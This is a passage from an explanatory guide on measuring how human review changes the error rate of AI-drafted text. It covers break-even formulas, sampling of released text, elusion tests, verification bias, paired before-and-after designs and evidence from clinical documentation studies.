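Real reviewers may be worse at telling errors from correct text. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, and with the publisher's *w* and *d*, review would raise the error rate from 8% to 9.3%.

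### The break-even point

Review improves accuracy only when it fixes more errors than it creates. The two are equal when

*e* = *f* × *d* / (*s*(1 − *w*) + *f* × *d*)

For the publisher's reviewers, this is 0.013 / (0.57 + 0.013), or about 2.2%. They would make drafts with a lower error rate slightly worse. If 1% of the claims were wrong, for example, they would fix 114 of the 200 errors but create 257 new ones.

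As drafts improve, reviewers have to fix a larger share of the errors to keep accuracy from falling, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct claims to spoil. For every 1% of correct claims they spoil, they have to fix 3% of the errors if the draft is 75% accurate, 19% if it is 95% accurate, and 99% if it is 99% accurate. A reviser who improves weak drafts can therefore make strong ones less accurate, as Reitich points out.

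Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found this pattern when 29 language models reconsidered their own answers without any new information. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But only 10.7% of its answers were wrong before revision, below its break-even rate of about 13.5%, so it fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. Instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers increased the damage more than the repairs.

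People can also make a good model's answers less accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who tried to detect lies with help from a model that was about 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, but the reverse was true on 15.5%, so replacing all of the model's answers with the groups' answers would have lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. People find both tasks difficult, and neither involved editing an article with sources available.

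### When the drafts improve

If a new model reduced the publisher's pre-review error rate to 2%, then by the formula, review would raise it to 2.1%. Review could still be worthwhile if reviewers removed dangerous errors and introduced only trivial ones. The publisher would need to calculate separate break-even points for serious and minor errors.

The reviewers' rates may also change as the drafts improve. The low-prevalence effect could lower their catch rate, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues can make checking more expensive. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own mistakes at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger model. If the publisher's catch rate fell to 40% and nothing else changed, the break-even point would rise to 3.3%.

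But the low-prevalence effect also tends to reduce false alarms. If the publisher's reviewers shifted to the lenient setting in the table, their break-even point would fall to about 0.7%, and they would still improve the text slightly at an error rate of 1%. The publisher can't tell which effect is larger without measuring its reviewers again.

Keeping reviewers motivated could be difficult too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* shows that if their pay depends only on the accuracy of the final text, the cost of getting them to make any effort grows without limit as the model improves. This is because their effort then barely affects the accuracy of the text, and so barely affects their pay.

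In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates a different break-even point, based on time. If it takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error in a draft, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with it after release, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts (5/590) contain an error. Above that threshold, someone who knows the true error rate and wants to save time overall will check less as the model improves. The share of drafts released with an error therefore stays at 0.85%, and a better model only saves time. Lijo leaves out false alarms and assumes that every repair succeeds, so the threshold would be higher for a reviewer who sometimes makes drafts worse.

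Stopping a review too early can leave errors in the text. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

The publisher would therefore need good evidence that its drafts had passed the break-even point. If it checked 133 independent claims and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.2%. Because errors cluster within articles, it would need to check more claims in practice.

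### Requiring evidence for each change

The break-even point is 2.2% when reviewers spoil 1.3% of correct claims (*f* × *d*). The publisher could reduce that share by requiring reviewers to record a source that contradicts a claim before they change it. A reviewer who doubts that the bridge opened in 1932 would then have to look up the year, and would often find that the draft was right.

If this rule cut harmful changes to a tenth of their current number, review would leave 3.6% of claims wrong and the break-even point would fall to about 0.2%. The rule would also stop some good corrections, since a reviewer may rightly doubt a claim but fail to find a source. Even so, the catch rate could fall from 60% to 46% before the released text became less accurate than it is without the rule.

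Research on speech recognition gives some support for this. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own transcripts of recordings. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had none, depending on the set of recordings, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio. With the audio, it also repaired fewer errors in its own transcripts, but more in another system's.

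The comparison is imperfect because the instructions also differed and some of the errors were only differences in spelling. A second model, Voxtral, rarely made edits and showed no consistent drop in damage. In one example of a failed correction, the drug named in the recording was oxiconazole, which the transcript gave as "oxyconosol". Without the audio, Gemini changed this to "oxycontin", a different drug.

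### Reviewing only part of the text

Suppose the publisher's reviewers check a random half of the claims. The reviewed half ends up with an error rate of 4.6% and the other half stays at 8%, so the overall rate is 6.3%. If they check a share *r* instead, the result is

(1 − *r*) × pre-review error rate + *r* × post-review error rate

Reviewing each additional randomly chosen claim brings the same average benefit, so if it is worth reviewing half of the claims for accuracy alone, it is worth reviewing them all. Below the break-even point, it is best to review none. According to Jaraiedi, Segall and Rajamohan, the quality expert W. Edwards Deming similarly recommended inspecting either everything or nothing when the quality of a process is stable.

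The publisher can do better by choosing which claims to review. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, a fifth of the claims were of risky kinds, and 20% of those were wrong, compared with 5% of the others. If the reviewers have the same rates for both groups, checking only the 4,000 risky claims leaves an overall error rate of 5.9%, while checking a random half of all the claims leaves 6.3% and takes more than twice as much work. The other 16,000 claims are still worth reviewing because their error rate is above the break-even point, but checking all of them would remove only about 260 more errors, compared with 410 from the risky ones.

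### A second reviewer

If a second reviewer with the same rates goes through the edited text, the error rate falls from 4.6% to 3.2%, and a third reduces it to 2.6%. Each pass brings it closer to the break-even point of 2.2% but never below it. In 1987 Jaraiedi, Kochhar and Jaisingh presented a model for finding how many complete inspections a batch needs to meet a quality target. No number of reviews would meet the publisher's target of 99% accuracy unless its reviewers introduced fewer errors.

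These figures assume that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. Statistical Engineering's *Repeated Inspections* warns that this assumption is often wrong. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. But if each catches 80% of wrong names and dates and 40% of misinterpretations, and their misses are independent within each kind, together they catch 96% of the first kind and 64% of the second. With equal numbers of each kind, that is 80% of all errors.

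The benefit of a second review can shrink or disappear. Suppose the second reviewer still catches 60% of the errors that the first one introduced, but only 30% of those that the first one missed. The error rate then falls only to 4.1%. If the second reviewer catches none of the errors that the first one missed, the error rate rises to 5.1%, because the second review introduces more errors than it fixes.

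*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) concluded that two inspectors were better than one, and that the method of combining their verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%. That result depended on choosing the best incentives for each inspector. Repetition may stop helping sooner with language models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of revision and found almost no gain after the first, even when different models took turns.

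The second reviewer could do less work by checking only what the first one changed. The first reviewer changes about 1,200 claims, of which 960 are errors they caught and 239 are correct claims they made wrong. If the second reviewer can see both versions and the evidence, and properly fixes 80% (an invented figure) of the 287 errors among these claims, the released text will have an error rate of about 3.5%. That is nearly as good as a full second review, for about 6% of the work. This check would not help with the 640 errors that the first reviewer missed.

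### How uncertain the result is

Each rate in the formula comes from a sample. Suppose the publisher used samples like those described earlier, with 1,000 labelled claims, 200 planted errors and 200 adjudicated flags. The table shows how the post-review error rate changes when one rate moves across its 95% interval and the others stay the same:

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval | Post-review error rate |
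|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-review error rate, *e* | 8% | 6.0% to 10.6% | 3.8% to 5.7% |
| Catch rate, *s* | 60% | 53% to 67% | 5.2% to 4.1% |
| Failed corrections, *w* | 5% | 2% to 11% | 4.5% to 4.9% |
| False alarm rate, *f* | 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.1% | 4.4% to 4.9% |
| Harmful changes, *d* | 50% | 38% to 62% | 4.3% to 4.9% |

The post-review error rate would be 2.8% if all five rates were at the favourable ends of their intervals, and 7.3% if all were at the unfavourable ends. Both extremes are unlikely. If the sampling errors are independent, combining them gives a range of roughly 3.6% to 5.9%. Even 2.8% is well above the 1% that the publisher states.

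The pre-review error rate contributes the most uncertainty to the range, so the publisher should first sample claims from more articles to narrow it. The break-even point, which could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.9% at the extremes, doesn't depend on that rate. The publisher would learn more about it by adjudicating additional flags, since the false alarm and harmful change rates both depend on them.

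## Checking the released text

The post-review error rate of 4.6% is a prediction calculated from rates that the publisher measured at different times and in different ways, some of them with planted errors. It assumes that reviewers work as well on an ordinary day as they did during those measurements. To test the prediction, the publisher has to check a sample of the text it released.

A mismatch would help locate the problem. If 7% of the released claims were wrong and the other rates were right, the reviewers' real catch rate would be about 29% instead of 60%. The planted errors might have been too easy to catch, or the reviewers might have had more time during the test.

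The publisher should save each article exactly as readers get it, with its headline and captions, and list the claims from that copy. A list made from the drafts would leave out anything that reviewers added.

### Why rechecking the changes is not enough

The easiest check is to look again at only the claims that reviewers changed, but it misses errors in the claims they left alone. The publisher's reviewers changed about 1,200 of the 20,000 claims. An expert who rechecked those 1,200 would find about 287 errors and miss another 640 among the 18,800 unchanged claims. The publisher might then count only the 287 errors and overstate the accuracy of its text as 98.6%.

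*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no statistical method can get around this. The expert's results for the 1,200 changed claims would be the same whether the unchanged claims were all correct or all wrong, so those results alone are compatible with any error rate from 1.4% to 95%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a test result mainly in patients whose test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

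| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy. Scaling the counts for normal and abnormal scans up to all patients in each group gives 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57%.

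The correction works only if enough people with normal scans have a biopsy. If those 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected catch rate would have been 77%. With one cancer it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

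A subtler version of the bias occurs when people check the two groups by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better method for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. The publisher would make this mistake if it sent the changed claims to a historian with access to an archive but checked the unchanged ones with a quick web search. The search would miss some of the errors that the reviewers missed.

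### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over all the relevant documents from a huge collection. They use searches and software to choose which documents to read, and may never open the rest. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of the unread documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of those documents.

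Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a search of 100,000 sentences did not select 70,000 of them. If people read a random 300 of those 70,000 and find nothing relevant, they can be 97.5% confident that the search missed at most 853 relevant sentences. The limit rises to 1,287 if they find one relevant sentence and to 1,668 if they find two.

The publisher can do the same with its 18,800 unchanged claims. Suppose it draws 450 at random and finds 15 wrong. The elusion rate is then 3.3% (95% interval 2.0% to 5.4%), close to the 3.4% the calculation predicts.

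The same sample gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the reviewers caught 960 errors, the rate could be anywhere from 48% to 72%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators exaggerate how precisely a sample can measure recall, the legal equivalent of the catch rate, partly by quoting a margin of error that applies to something else.

Legal practice also shows the risk of relying on a standard sample size. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". A two-point margin is too wide for a publisher that wants to tell 1% from 2%, though at an elusion rate of 3.4% the actual margin would be about 0.7 points.

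A low elusion rate doesn't prove that reviewers are good at finding errors, because the drafts may have contained few to begin with. For readers, the number of remaining errors matters more than whether it is low because of the drafts or the review.

### Sampling both groups

The elusion test alone would still understate the errors in the publisher's articles. Reading a legal document does not make it less relevant, but editing a claim can make it wrong. The changed claims are only 6% of the released text, yet they contain 31% of its errors:

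| | Claims | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by reviewers | 18,800 | 640 | 3.4% |
| Changed by reviewers | 1,200 | 287 | 24% |
| All released claims | 20,000 | 927 | 4.6% |

The publisher therefore has to sample both groups and weight the results, as with risky and ordinary claims in the drafts. Suppose it adds 150 changed claims to the 450 unchanged ones and finds that 36 of them are wrong. The estimate for all the released text is

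0.94 × 3.3% + 0.06 × 24% = 4.6%

Without the weights, the result would be 8.5%, and review would seem to have made the articles worse.

A plain random sample of the released text is the better choice for an outside auditor because it needs no weights or record of what reviewers changed. If 28 of 600 sampled claims are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4.7%, with an interval from about 3.2% to 6.7%. If the sample has six claims from each of 100 articles, and the correlation between errors in the same article is 0.1, the interval widens to between 3.0% and 7.2%. Both intervals exclude the publisher's 1%, even allowing for rounding.

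The plain sample estimates the overall rate about as precisely as the weighted one, but it would contain only about 36 changed claims. If nine of those were wrong, the interval for their error rate would run from 14% to 41%. With 150 changed claims, the interval runs from 18% to 31%. A publisher that wants to know how much damage its reviewers do should sample the groups separately.

### When the sample contains no errors

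Suppose the publisher improves its process, checks 300 released claims and finds no errors. The error rate is then probably below about 1%, but the text may still contain errors. If 1% of the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

The general version is called the rule of three. If a sample of *n* independent claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the exact sample sizes: 59 error-free claims for a limit of 5%, 149 for 2%, 299 for 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

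Even very accurate text can fail such a test. If only 0.2% of the released claims were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain at least one error 45% of the time. One error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. A publisher that wants to allow for one error and show a rate below 1% needs a sample of about 470 claims.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample in which no errors are found. If errors within an article have a correlation of 0.1, ten claims from each of 30 articles provide only about as much information as 158 independent claims, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.9%. Taking one claim from each of 300 articles avoids this problem but takes longer. If each article takes an hour to start and each claim takes six minutes, the check would take 330 hours instead of 60.

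After a failed test, the publisher should correct the errors found in the sample, but it can't then count the corrected sample as a pass. Correcting the 28 errors in the sample of 600 would reduce the total number of errors from 927 to 899, and the error rate from 4.6% to 4.5%. If the publisher reviews the articles again, it needs a new random sample to measure the result, because the first one influenced the review.

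Repeating the test until it succeeds is also misleading. If the true error rate is 1%, a publisher that draws up to ten samples of 300 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one without errors. Lewis and colleagues describe a related habit among lawyers. After each batch, the lawyers estimate what share of the relevant documents they have found, and they stop the first time the estimate reaches their target, which on average is too early. In a simple case where every document is relevant, the target is half and the sample has ten documents, they stop after finding about 45%.

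The publisher should decide on the sample size, the rules and the number of attempts before it sees any results. If it plans more than one attempt, each has to meet a stricter standard.

### Judging the same claims before and after review

To measure how much review improves the text, the publisher could take one sample of draft claims and a separate sample of released ones. A paired design is more efficient. The publisher draws claims from the saved drafts, finds what became of each one in the released article, and has labellers judge both versions. Each claim then has one of four histories:

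| Draft | Released text | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct (repaired) | 4.56% |
| Correct | Wrong (harmful change) | 1.20% |
| Wrong | Wrong (missed or badly corrected) | 3.44% |
| Correct | Correct | 90.80% |

The first and third rows add up to the pre-review error rate of 8.0%, and the second and third add up to the post-review rate of 4.6%. Because both rates include the third row, the review gap between them is the share of repairs minus the share of harmful changes, 4.56% − 1.20%, or about 3.4 percentage points.

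Pairing needs fewer claims because the two versions come from the same articles. With separate samples, the draft sample might include more obscure local history than the released one, and review would then seem to have removed more errors than it did. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error for the publisher's gap is about 1.5 points, ignoring clustering. Two separate samples of 1,000 claims would give a margin of 2.1 points, and each would need about 2,100 claims to match the margin from pairing.

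The labellers should not know whether they are judging the draft or the released text, because they may check a sentence less carefully if they know an editor has approved it. If the draft gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened and the released article gives 1933, a labeller should see only one of the two sentences, mixed in with sentences from other articles. The publisher should assign the versions to labellers at random, so that a strict labeller doesn't end up with most of the drafts. It also has to remove tracked changes and anything else that reveals the version.

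Claims whose wording and context did not change need only one judgement. This saves almost half the work. It also prevents the publisher from counting a repair that nobody made, which could happen if a labeller judged the same sentence twice and called it wrong the first time and correct the second.

If the publisher only wants to know the gap, it can save more work by sampling only from the changed claims, since unchanged claims don't contribute to it. Judging both versions of 200 changed claims would give a margin of about 0.7 points, half the margin from the 1,000 pairs. This sample would give a precise estimate of the error that review removed, 3.4 points, but it wouldn't measure how much was left, because it excludes the 640 errors that reviewers missed.

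Pairs also leave out claims that reviewers added or deleted. The publisher should count both, check a sample of the additions, and see whether the deleted claims were true.

### Errors by the people who check

The fewer errors the released text contains, the more the labellers' own mistakes distort the measured error rate. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 claims are wrong and the labellers find all 200 of them, but also mark 1% of the correct claims as wrong. That adds 198 false alarms and raises the measured error rate to 2.0%, almost twice the true rate.

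The same labellers would inflate the pre-review figure much less, raising a true rate of 8% only to 8.9%. Review that cut errors by a factor of eight would therefore appear to have cut them by a factor of 4.5.

A second person can remove most of these false alarms by rechecking every claim a labeller marks as wrong, which may be only a few dozen in a sample of 600. Also rechecking a random share of the passed claims avoids verification bias.

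Missed errors also affect the rule of three. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that its upper limit has to be divided by the labellers' catch rate. If labellers catch at least 80% of errors and find none in 300 claims, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%.

Labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap between the measured error rate of 4.7% and the publisher's claim of 99% accuracy. If the true error rate were 1%, the labellers would have had to mark about 3.7% of the correct claims as wrong to get 4.7%. If the publisher suspects that they did, it can have someone recheck the 28 claims marked as wrong.

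### A model from speech recognition

The dictation study by Zhou and colleagues followed the same 217 notes from the first draft to the final version. The drafts came from speech recognition software and not from a language model, but the design would suit either:

| Version | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 8,161 | 7.4 | 63.6% |
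| After a transcriptionist edited it | 461 | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed it | 328 | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists' review reduced the total number of errors by 94%, and the physicians' review then reduced the remaining errors by 29%. A publisher that had measured only the drafts and the final text could have credited the physicians with the transcriptionists' work. The physicians did better on clinically significant errors, reducing them from 41 to 21.

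Checking the final text also showed that some reviews were careless. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank marked with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note still described a "groin mass" as a "grown mass", a software error that two people had missed.

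Each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors that the other found. Most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information. If annotators missed the same share of errors throughout, the transcriptionists' text would have had about 0.5 errors per 100 words instead of 0.4.

The reference transcript may also have favoured the edited versions, because the person who made it worked from the recording but had the transcriptionist's text at hand. If both misheard a word the same way, the study would not have counted an error. The paper does not mention hiding from the annotators which version they were marking. Physicians also added information to 59 notes before signing them, and a recording can't show whether those additions were true. None of these problems could plausibly explain a fall from 7.4 to 0.4, but they could matter to a publisher trying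 to tell 1% from 2%.

### Few studies follow language model drafts to the end

Few studies have measured errors both in language model drafts and in the final text after ordinary review. *For the record* covers 57 studies of AI in clinical documentation, mostly from 2023 onwards. It still relies on the speech recognition figures from 2018 to show that human review reduces errors.

Many of the newer studies examine only one stage. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* reports 127 errors in 44 draft notes, 88 of them omissions, but these counts are for the drafts, not the notes that went into patients' records. Taylor and colleagues also had physicians rate drafts, while Guo and colleagues classified edits without establishing whether the edited text was correct.

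The study by Song and colleagues comes closer to a paired design, because its raters scored both the drafts and the edited notes for the same patients. However, a score out of 5 can't be converted into an error rate. The trial of discharge documents for children tracked 44 draft errors through clinicians' edits, but they were of only two kinds.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested review under time pressure. For each of 100 hospital stays, a junior doctor spent ten minutes reading the patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one by a language model and one by the patient's own doctors. The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the model's text, compared with 44.8% of the text by the patients' own doctors.

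Senior doctors then compared the edited summaries without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written the originals. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in how much false or invented detail the summaries contained. They preferred the summary that began as a doctor's text in 52 comparisons and the one that began as the model's in 19. Most of the differences were slight, but the result suggests that the editors left or introduced more errors when they started from a model's draft.

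Small and colleagues did not count errors before and after editing, so their study gives no catch rate or review gap. It also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. The hospital has since changed the tool so that each fact in a draft has a citation to the note it came from. The citations should make checking easier, but only a new measurement could show by how much.

### What a published figure should state

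A reader should be able to tell from a published figure what the publisher counted and how. The hypothetical publisher could replace "about 90% accurate before review and 99% after" with:

> "We drew 600 claims at random from 100 of our 500 released articles. Labellers who had not reviewed the articles found 28 wrong, or 4.7% (95% interval 3.0% to 7.2%, allowing for errors that cluster within articles). In a random sample of 1,000 claims from the unreviewed drafts, 8.0% were wrong (6.0% to 10.6%). We count a claim as wrong if a reliable source contradicts it or we can find no evidence for it."

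The statement should link to the full rules and give the model's name and version, the dates of the articles and the date of the check. It should also report any claims that labellers could not settle, how often the labellers disagreed, and how many claims reviewers added or deleted. It should give separate figures for omissions and for serious errors. If the publisher has not measured the share of articles with at least one error, it should say so, because many readers will take "95% accurate" to mean that 95% of the articles have no errors.

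If the post-review figure comes only from the formula, the publisher should call it a calculation. "We estimate that 4.6% of claims are wrong, based on separate tests of our drafts and reviewers" is honest, but such an estimate is weaker evidence than a sample of the released text. The publisher should also report failed checks, so that a reader who sees one clean sample of 300 knows how many earlier samples failed.

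### When to measure again

Both the drafts and the released text need to be measured again when the model is replaced or updated, or when its instructions, its access to search, or the subjects it writes about change.

A change to the review process is a reason to check the released text. Examples are new reviewers, tighter deadlines, a new automated checker, and a rule that reviewers must cite a source for each edit. These changes affect only the released text, so the publisher can keep its pre-review figure. A sudden fall in the number of edits, or several serious complaints from readers in a short time, is also a reason to check.

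To catch changes that come without warning, such as a supplier's unannounced model update, the publisher can check one random claim from each of 50 released articles every month. If the error rate stays at 4.6%, six or more of the 50 claims will be wrong only about once every three years, so six errors would be a reasonable trigger for a full measurement. If the rate jumped to 15%, the chance of reaching that trigger in the first month would be 78%. If it rose to 8%, the chance would be only about 21% each month, so the publisher should also combine the monthly results. After a year, it would have checked 600 claims, as many as in the original check, but they would show the average error rate for the year rather than the current rate.
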